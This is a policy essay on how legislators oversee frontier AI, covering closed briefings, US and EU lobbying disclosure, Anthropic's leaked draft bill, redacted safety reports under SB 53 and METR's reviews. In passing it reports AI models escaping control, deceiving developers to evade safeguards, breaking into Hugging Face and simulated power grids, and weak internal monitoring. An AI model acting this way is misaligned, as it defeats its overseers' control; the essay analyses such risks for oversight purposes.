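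The bill, SB 813, would create a state commission and a process for approving independent organizations to evaluate AI systems. Certification would be voluntary for developers. The evaluators might set standards for cybersecurity, models that act on their own, and models that could copy themselves out of a company's control. Becker could not tell whether these standards would repeat the federal ones, add to them or conflict with them.

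Conflict could have serious consequences, because federal officials had argued that some state AI laws were invalid or could expose companies to federal liability, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against another state's AI law. Becker also pointed out that the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. California's legislators therefore had to guess how the framework, which they could not read, might be used against a law that Congress had not forbidden.

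Becker contrasted this with California's process. An early version of SB 813 linked certification to companies' legal liability, and consumer advocates opposed it. Legislators removed the provision in public, and the advocates dropped their opposition. The example shows how outsiders can correct a rule they are able to read, although Becker had voted for the bill and was not a neutral judge of it.

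The August press leaks had revealed that the federal review covered only closed models, but California's legislators could not safely draft a statute around a journalist's paraphrase. Becker's strongest argument was that the legislature's session was almost over, and records released after it ended could not inform the votes. To solve this problem, legislators needed only the text of the rules, not secret test results.

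### What a real check requires

Independent experts are the most important thing missing from the AI sessions. An expert who only watches a company's demonstration cannot do much. The committee's own engineer should choose at least some of the targets, run the model in place of the company's staff, and keep the logs. The result might still be classified or commercially sensitive, but somebody other than the developer would have produced it.

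The government's testers could check private claims for Congress, if legislators can trust them to report unwelcome results. Trusting them became harder in the fall of 2026. By then, the Commerce Department's testing unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If the White House can influence both the rules for reviewing models and the people who test them, a committee that hears from the White House and the testers separately may not be getting independent opinions. Britain's AI Security Institute might have offered another view, but the June export order cut it off from Mythos, according to Straight Arrow.

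Cleared staff matter because members have little time and often miss meetings, as the May 13 absences showed. An aide can read the whole report, compare it with last year's and call the engineer who wrote it. Aides need a clearance to read classified material, and getting one can take months, so a committee has to start the process before it knows which model will concern it. The Iraq case suggests that giving aides access is not enough unless someone is assigned to read the document and warn members about the dissents.

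The people in the room should include someone with a reason to disagree. When officials are defending their own policy, the obvious choice is a member of the opposing party. When a company is presenting its product, a rival's engineer or a university critic may be more useful than the opposing party if both parties have the same worries about China. The company could fairly object to showing a competitor its trade secrets, so an academic under a confidentiality agreement is the easier choice.

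Legislators need time to check what they are told before they decide. Senators had about ten days with the Iraq estimate, and California's legislators faced a deadline that fell before any records request could be answered. A committee can save time by sending every developer the same written questions before a briefing, including how many attempts each demonstrated attack took, so that its staff can spend the meeting on the answers.

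Finally, legislators need a way to act on what they learn. In June, a group of House members asked the Commerce Department to explain the factual basis of its order against Anthropic and proposed a classified roundtable if necessary, according to a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). In August, 19 House Democrats asked the speaker to have AI companies' chief executives testify, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). In September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). All three requests came from members of the minority party, which cannot normally schedule a hearing or bring a bill to a vote by itself.

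The majority had those powers. Garbarino concluded from the Mythos demonstration that Congress needed "to act soon". Three months after those remarks, Speaker Mike Johnson joined President Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

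## Whether confidentiality hides lobbying

In May 2026 Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to the House Homeland Security Committee. By September it was also giving congressional offices a confidential draft of an AI safety law. Companies have a constitutional right to petition the government, so doing both was not improper. But secrecy that protects a warning about a dangerous model can also hide a request for favorable rules, and people who know only that a company met legislators can't tell which of the two the legislators heard.

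### One meeting, two purposes

Legislators who want to know what an unreleased model can do usually have to ask its developer, a company that their law will regulate.

Suppose the developer whose model broke into 14 of 20 simulated power networks describes the break-ins in a classified briefing, then says they are why Congress should override state AI laws and pay for grid repairs. The warning is true, and the request may be sensible. But the warning makes the request seem urgent, and no one from a state government is there to reply that state AI laws don't delay the repairs.

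The company can steer its listeners without saying anything false. If it wants money for utilities, it can dwell on the 14 successes. If it wants to avoid compulsory testing, it can dwell on the six failures and the safeguards that stop customers from repeating the attack. A committee with the full results could see both the successes and the failures.

### What US law counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and report. Title 2 of the U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as an oral or written communication to certain officials, made on a client's behalf, about federal legislation (including proposals for it), rules, executive orders and other government policies, the running of a federal program or contract, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. The officials include members of Congress, their staff, everyone in the Executive Office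 of the President and senior agency officials. A company that uses its own employees to lobby counts as its own client.

This definition depends on the subject of a conversation, whether or not the speaker asks for anything. A developer that describes its model's capabilities to an aide who is drafting a bill on such models has probably made a lobbying contact, even if it recommends nothing. The act therefore doesn't separate informing from persuading, but it lists 19 exceptions, four of which could apply to confidential talks about AI.

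| Exception | What it covers | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Testimony to a committee, subcommittee or task force of Congress, and material submitted for a hearing's public record | An informal briefing is probably not testimony |
| Written answers | Information given in writing after an official asks for something specific | Spoken answers still count as contacts |
| Compelled statements | Anything that a subpoena, law or regulation requires | The company must have had no choice |
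| Protected information | Contacts that nobody could report without disclosing information that the law forbids them to disclose | Reports contain so little detail that this should be rare |

The exception for testimony makes sense for an open hearing, where anyone can hear what the witness wants. But the words "public record" apply only to submitted material, so the exception seems to cover spoken testimony in a closed session too. A chief executive could argue there for weaker testing rules without it counting as a lobbying contact, and the public could not read the argument.

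The exception for written answers lets an aide ask an engineer how many attempts an attack took without making the engineer a lobbyist. But the aide can make the request orally, so there may be no record of who suggested it. A company that wants to send a memo can informally mention that the memo exists and wait for the aide to ask for it.

The exception for protected information applies only when reporting a contact would itself reveal that information, so it does not exempt every classified briefing. A company can usually report that it contacted the House about cybersecurity without describing any security flaws. The exception also does not clearly cover a company's own trade secrets, since the law generally leaves a company free to disclose them.

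The act's definition of a lobbyist probably matters more than any of these exceptions. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities, including preparation. For someone who works full time for one company, that is about 13 of the 65 working days in a quarter. A chief executive could spend a week preparing for meetings and another week holding them without reaching that threshold. A company must register only if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than a set amount on lobbying each quarter, originally $10,000 and adjusted for inflation.

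Officials can protect themselves a little by asking who is lobbying them. If an official asks during an oral lobbying contact, a provision in the U.S. Code (2010) requires the person making the contact to state whether they are registered and which client they represent.

### What the reports leave out

Registered companies and lobbying firms file a report every quarter. They list the client, the lobbyists, an estimate of the money spent, and the issues, with bill numbers where practicable. They also report whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or particular federal agencies, but not which members or committees the lobbyists met, when they met them, or what they asked for. Companies on opposite sides of a bill can therefore file almost identical reports.

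The European Union makes more information about lobbying public. Its transparency register, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission have shared since 2021, lists organizations that try to influence EU policy, along with their interests and yearly spending. Organizations must register to get some kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners. Commissioners and their senior staff have published their meetings with lobbyists since late 2014. In 2025 the Commission extended this requirement to all its managers and began requiring minutes.

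| | US quarterly report | European Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is lobbying | Client and individual lobbyists | Organization |
| Money spent | Estimate for the quarter | Yearly figure or range, in the register |
| Which official they met | Only the chamber or agency | Named official |
| When they met | Only the quarter | Date |
| What they discussed | General issues and bill numbers | Subject, and minutes since 2025 |

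Since late 2023, after a bribery scandal, members of the European Parliament have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. A member with a compelling reason to keep a meeting confidential instead declares it to the Parliament's president, who can keep the declaration private, remove names or delay publication. An MEP who hears from a company about an unpatched flaw could therefore protect the information while the president still knew that the meeting took place.

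Outsiders can use these records to count meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Nobody could make the same count for Congress from lobbying reports. The European system still relies heavily on organizations to describe themselves accurately, and a list of meetings can't show whether a company persuaded anyone.

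### Senator Schumer's closed forums

On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Schumer also invited critics and worker representatives, including the AI researcher Deborah Raji, the civil rights leader Maya Wiley and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. More than 60 senators attended, but the forum was closed to reporters and the public.

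The forums were not committee meetings, so no committee had to vote in public to close them. Schumer defended the format by arguing that people speak more candidly in private. Senators at the first forum had to submit their questions in writing, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors with "no questions asked". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away and asked why Congress would invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise it in private.

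The forums were shallow secrets, since the public knew who attended and when, and Schumer's office published written statements from participants. Statements written for publication are exempt from the lobbying law, but that exemption hides nothing because anyone can read them. The senators also heard spoken exchanges, which could have been more useful or more self-serving than the statements, but there is no transcript to compare with them.

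In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nondefense AI research and left committees to write most of the rules. The AI Now Institute and other groups responded with a "shadow report" arguing that the roadmap favored industry over the public. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law since.

The companies welcomed the research money, but that is weak evidence that the closed forums produced it. A government commission had recommended the same sum in 2021, two years before the first forum. Congress's failure to regulate AI has other explanations, including disagreement between the parties. A transcript would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether anyone challenged the companies on particular rules and how they replied.

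### Sam Altman's week in Washington

Sam Altman's visit in July 2026 more clearly combined a warning with a request. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in more than a week earlier, and officials were days from finishing their framework for reviewing new models. Altman came to preview OpenAI's next models, and the company had a direct interest in how officials would review them.

OpenAI was open about some of this. Chris Lehane, its head of global public affairs, told reporters at a July 21 briefing that the United States needed a national standard and a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists, according to Claims Journal. Constantin (2026) cited an Axios report that Altman would push for speedy approval of the new model in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*. Quartz (2026) reported that the agenda also included a debate over open-weight models.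 OpenAI sells access to its best models, so restrictions on models that anyone can download could affect its competitors.

On July 29 Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and was expected to see Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee. The public knows this because the senators' spokespeople told Reuters (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). Altman told reporters he had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus of the day's meetings.

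Altman declined to tell reporters what the new model could do and said he had not discussed specific legislative proposals. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) reports that when asked when OpenAI would release the model, he answered, "That's part of what we're here to talk about." He also planned to meet Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that week.

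The Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbying contact covers talking to White House staff about how the government should review models, or to senators about a possible federal law, so it makes little difference that Altman avoided specific bills. But these meetings would not necessarily appear in a report. The law requires companies to list the chambers and agencies that their lobbyists contacted, and Altman is a lobbyist only if he crosses the 20 percent line. OpenAI's registered lobbyists presumably contacted the Senate that quarter anyway, so its report would list the Senate whether or not Altman had come.

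Altman's public positions are also hard for outsiders to reconcile. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026) reported that in June he urged lawmakers to fund testing at the Commerce Department instead of requiring approval before release. In July he supported cybersecurity guardrails but would not commit to mandatory vetting. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. These views could be compatible, or he could have changed his mind after the hack. His private requests would show which, but only the people at the meetings know what he asked for.

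### The draft law that leaked

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. Three anonymous sources had told Politico that the company was pitching the text to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, and a spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had advocated openly since June.

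The public proposals and the draft did share a structure, but they differed where it mattered to Anthropic's business.

| | What Anthropic asked for publicly in June | What the confidential draft provided |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Governments could block or deter models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
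| State laws | Congress should not block them without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks | Federal law would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Testing | Independent safety tests for the most powerful models | Evaluators would register with Commerce, and the developers could pay them if payment did not depend on the result |

The June column comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The draft's terms appear in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

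Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft set no standards or licenses for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Because the evaluator might be the government's only source of information inside a laboratory, a lenient one could also leave the Commerce Department without evidence to take to court.

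Anthropic had a particular reason to care about the power to block models, since the Commerce Department's June order had forced its two best models offline. According to Stanciuc, the draft would have barred every other agency from suspending a model and required Commerce to go to court. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Readers could check both accounts against the draft only because somebody had leaked it.

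The best statement of the company's side is Cimino's full reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says that federal policymakers wanted to see the public proposals as a bill, so Anthropic wrote one and shared it with "a small number" of offices working on the subject. Cimino also says that the damage thresholds came from existing California law, and that members of Congress who dislike AI regulation might accept a federal law only if it limited the states. Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws and to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

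On December 7 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that he had not read the text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that the team had gone beyond its intended task, and that the company had made mistakes in the process.

If offices did ask, Anthropic might argue that the draft was a written answer to a request for specific information, and so not a lobbying contact. The argument is weak, because proposing the wording of a law goes beyond supplying information. Settling it would change little, because Anthropic already reports federal lobbying, and its quarterly report would show that it had lobbied on AI whether or not the draft counted. The law did not require it to attach the text, so confidentiality concealed the terms of Anthropic's request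 more than the fact that it was lobbying.

Those terms contained no dangerous facts. The candour argument is some reason to keep the draft private, since people trying out wording may not want every version treated as a final demand. Any bill would also become public when a member introduced it. But by then the first draft has often settled which questions members argue about, and Congress can attach finished text to a large bill with little time for debate. Supporters of three chip export bills were trying to do this with the annual defense bill in September.

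Publication drew criticism from people the offices had not consulted. Within four days Anthropic had agreed to change the draft and had "found itself on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The criticism would have been just as useful in September, when the offices first had the text, and Anthropic could have invited it then by posting the draft on its website.

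Anthropic's draft was unusual mainly because it leaked. Semafor reported that AI companies and public advocacy groups were also giving Senate staff comments on an unpublished AI safety bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Including advocacy groups makes it less likely that staff will hear only one side, but uninvited groups still can't comment. According to Newsquawk, Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold. If that is right, one company's objections delayed a bill that the public had not seen. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or stronger bill.

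### Money and influence

Lobbying reports show that AI developers are spending more. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period, and each company reported roughly $3 million for 2025. Meta spent far more, over $24 million in 2024, but its total covers every subject it lobbies on, from children's safety to taxes. The reports don't divide spending by issue, so they don't show how much Meta spent on AI.

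Election spending is much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). That was more than six times what it had reported for lobbying in all of 2025. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million to elect supporters of lighter regulation. In April Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, which collects voluntary employee donations for candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Such committees must name the candidates they support. A voter can find out whether AnthroPAC gave money to a representative, but not whether Anthropic's lobbyists visited that representative's office.

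There is less research on what lobbying achieves. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry could capture regulation, bending it to serve companies instead of the public. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take seriously. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned control over the information that reaches policymakers. A company can do all three in one confidential briefing. The study recorded what experts believed and did not measure whether industry influence had changed any law.

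Researchers have measured more about lobbying in general. In 2014 the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tested whether American lobbyists sell expertise or connections. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start lobbying on the new committee's subjects, which they would not be expected to do if they sold only expertise. The economists also found some experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but lobbyists earned a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise.

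In 2016 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and randomly described the attendees as either local constituents or donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment involved ordinary donors and an unrelated policy, so it doesn't show how an office would treat an AI laboratory. But it is a reason to want to know which offices a company visits, particularly when the company also spends money on elections.

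### Why legislators should still listen

Companies often know the facts best, and a legislature that refused to hear from them would write worse laws. A rule about who may test a model won't work if it ignores how developers store and run models, which their engineers can explain quickly. Excluding every company with an interest in the law from deliberations would leave few people who could describe an unreleased model.

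A company's warnings can also go against its commercial interest. Anthropic's warning about Mythos came with limits on who could use the model, which presumably reduced the company's sales. Its June proposals would apply to its own models. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in 2025 the company lobbied members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that this irritated the White House.

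Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic also left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had asked Congress to drop the three chip export bills. Anthropic lost allies by leaving, but this is limited evidence that it wasn't acting out of self-interest, because chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with it.

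The same doubt applies to other warnings that seem to hurt the company giving them. A company that describes its model as dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful. Strict rules can burden a start-up more than a rich company that already has a large safety staff. And a developer can sincerely believe in a danger while preferring the remedy that burdens it least, which is the criticism Hashim made of Anthropic's draft. Legislators can accept a company's warning and still question its remedy, without deciding whether the company is sincere.

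### Evidence that would separate informing from lobbying

Lobbyists usually give public-spirited reasons even in private, as Naurin found in Brussels and Stockholm, so the tone of a conversation is a poor guide to what they want. Outsiders can learn more by comparing what a company asks for in private with what it asks for in public. In 2023 *TIME* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, while the EU was deciding which systems to regulate most strictly. Some of the changes OpenAI proposed later appeared in the law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been publicly calling for AI regulation. The comparison was possible because Europeans can request the Commission's documents, but the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress.

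A committee can also learn from the facts a company volunteers, especially those that weaken its case. A developer that opposes mandatory testing but tells a committee about a dangerous ability that its own tests missed has given up an advantage. If every fact in a briefing supports the company's request, the company may be right, or it may have left out facts that don't support it. The committee's engineer could check by comparing the briefing with a random sample of the company's full test records.

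Knowing whether the request depends on the secret would also help. Suppose a developer asks for $200 million to repair power stations because of a flaw in a particular control system. An independent expert who has seen the flaw can judge whether the sum is reasonable. If the developer also asks Congress to override state disclosure laws, and the expert finds that the flaw has no bearing on them, then the second request was lobbying, even though it was made in a classified meeting.

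Measuring influence on legislation is harder. Researchers could compare company drafts with the bills that members later introduce, but matching text would not prove that a company had changed anyone's mind, because legislators often borrow wording from people who already agree with them. Researchers would learn more by checking whether offices that received a private briefing changed position soon afterward more often than similar offices that received none. They would need to know which offices were briefed and when, and American lobbying reports omit both.

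## Reports given to government in full and to the public in part

A developer's safety report on a powerful model usually contains some facts that would help an attacker and others that would help the public judge the developer. Several legislatures therefore let companies publish such reports with passages removed. In a two-version report, the government receives the full text and the public receives the redacted one. The European Union's system is close to this. California's law, much of which New York and Illinois have borrowed, looks similar but leaves the full text with the company.

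### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without real human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control.

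A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits these risks. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The public is therefore entitled only to summaries of the assessments, and the company chooses what goes into them before it removes anything.

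The developer may then remove passages when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of the removal as far as it can without revealing what the removal protects, and keep the removed text for five years. It does not need approval for the removal and does not have to send the removed text to the state.

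California receives some documents that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company proposes, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries could be the most useful filings, because outsiders can't test a model that a company has not released.

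Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control count as incidents only if someone is hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer would probably have to report a similar event only if it fit that exception.

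The state cannot be made to release these filings. Incident reports, the summaries about internal use and reports from employees who raise concerns are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the federal Freedom of Information Act.

State legislators have only slightly better access than the public. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The law gives legislators no right to these reports. The provision also does not mention the regular summaries about internal use, so the Legislature gave itself no express way to read this information about unreleased models.

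From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must combine information from those incidents and omit names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Few companies are large enough to face the law's heavier duties, so there may be so few incidents that combining them hides nearly everything that matters about them. The attorney general must write a similar yearly report on what employees have disclosed. The law does not require a yearly report on the internal-use summaries.

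### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be able to set out what developers must file and how, without a new law.

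Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its incident-reporting rules start on January 1, 2027. The law lets developers remove passages on the same grounds as California's. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted versions of what it has published, but can impose its own confidentiality procedures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

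According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Law firms disagree about what the state receives. DLA Piper (2026) and Skadden both write that the developer sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the developer provides a copy on request, and does not mention redactions. If officials see only the redacted copy, the developer decides which parts of its audit the regulator can read.

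Officials in the European Union get more information. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, removing only what national security law requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it, and the Commission can demand its documents and test its models.

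Article 78 of the Act requires officials who handle this material to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may ask only for data that they strictly need to assess a risk, and they must guard it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The public gets less information than in California. Companies that sign the code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

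| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
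| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, though the code often calls for outside testing |

### Who can tell whether a removal was justified

Suppose a Californian developer publishes a report on the model that broke into 14 of 20 simulated power networks, and removes two passages. One, marked "public safety", names the brand of control system that the model defeated every time. The other, marked "trade secrets", explains that the testers stopped after two days because the release date was close. A reader could not easily tell that the first removal protects utilities and the second protects the company from embarrassment.

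California's attorney general could probably demand the missing text in an investigation, since the company has to keep it. But the attorney general would first need a reason for suspicion, which the published version is unlikely to provide. An employee who knew why the testers stopped could report it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers give the attorney general access to their unredacted safety plans, according to Legiplex's bill summary. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 for reasons that had little to do with this provision.

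SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company can remove a sentence that weakens its case and still publish only true statements.

Auditors in Illinois will be better placed because they will have both versions. If a removal had no lawful ground, an auditor could in principle list it as a failure to comply. Nobody knows yet whether auditors will see this as part of their job, since the first audits are more than a year away. For now, the best evidence comes from a voluntary arrangement in which Anthropic let an outside group read what it had kept from the public.

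### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models. Its access to Anthropic's unpublished material has grown in steps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might act against people's interests. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a version with five extra passages.

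On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment here means models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

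They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same overall verdict but placed too much confidence in the monitoring.

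METR's second assessment went much further. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears on how soon models might improve themselves with little human help. Over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data, including training records, computing use, forecasts and test scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

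METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. A combined score across many benchmarks was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

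The public version leaves out most of the evidence behind this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, and could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

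### How the private evidence changed the picture

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that AI ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

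The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report also gave different impressions of the same estimate. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

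The public sentence, though not false, left out the company's own doubt on a subject for which its safety policy sets a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Publishing the doubt would not have helped anyone attack a computer system. Rivals might have learned a little about Anthropic's progress, but they could already read in the public version that the speed-up was below two.

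### What a reader of the public version gains

A reviewer with access to both versions can tell readers whether the gaps matter. In spring 2026 METR studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can rely on most of the public text. The November statement that most of the best evidence was missing gave readers reason to be more careful. Both statements turned what could have been deep secrets into shallow ones, because readers learned that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered.

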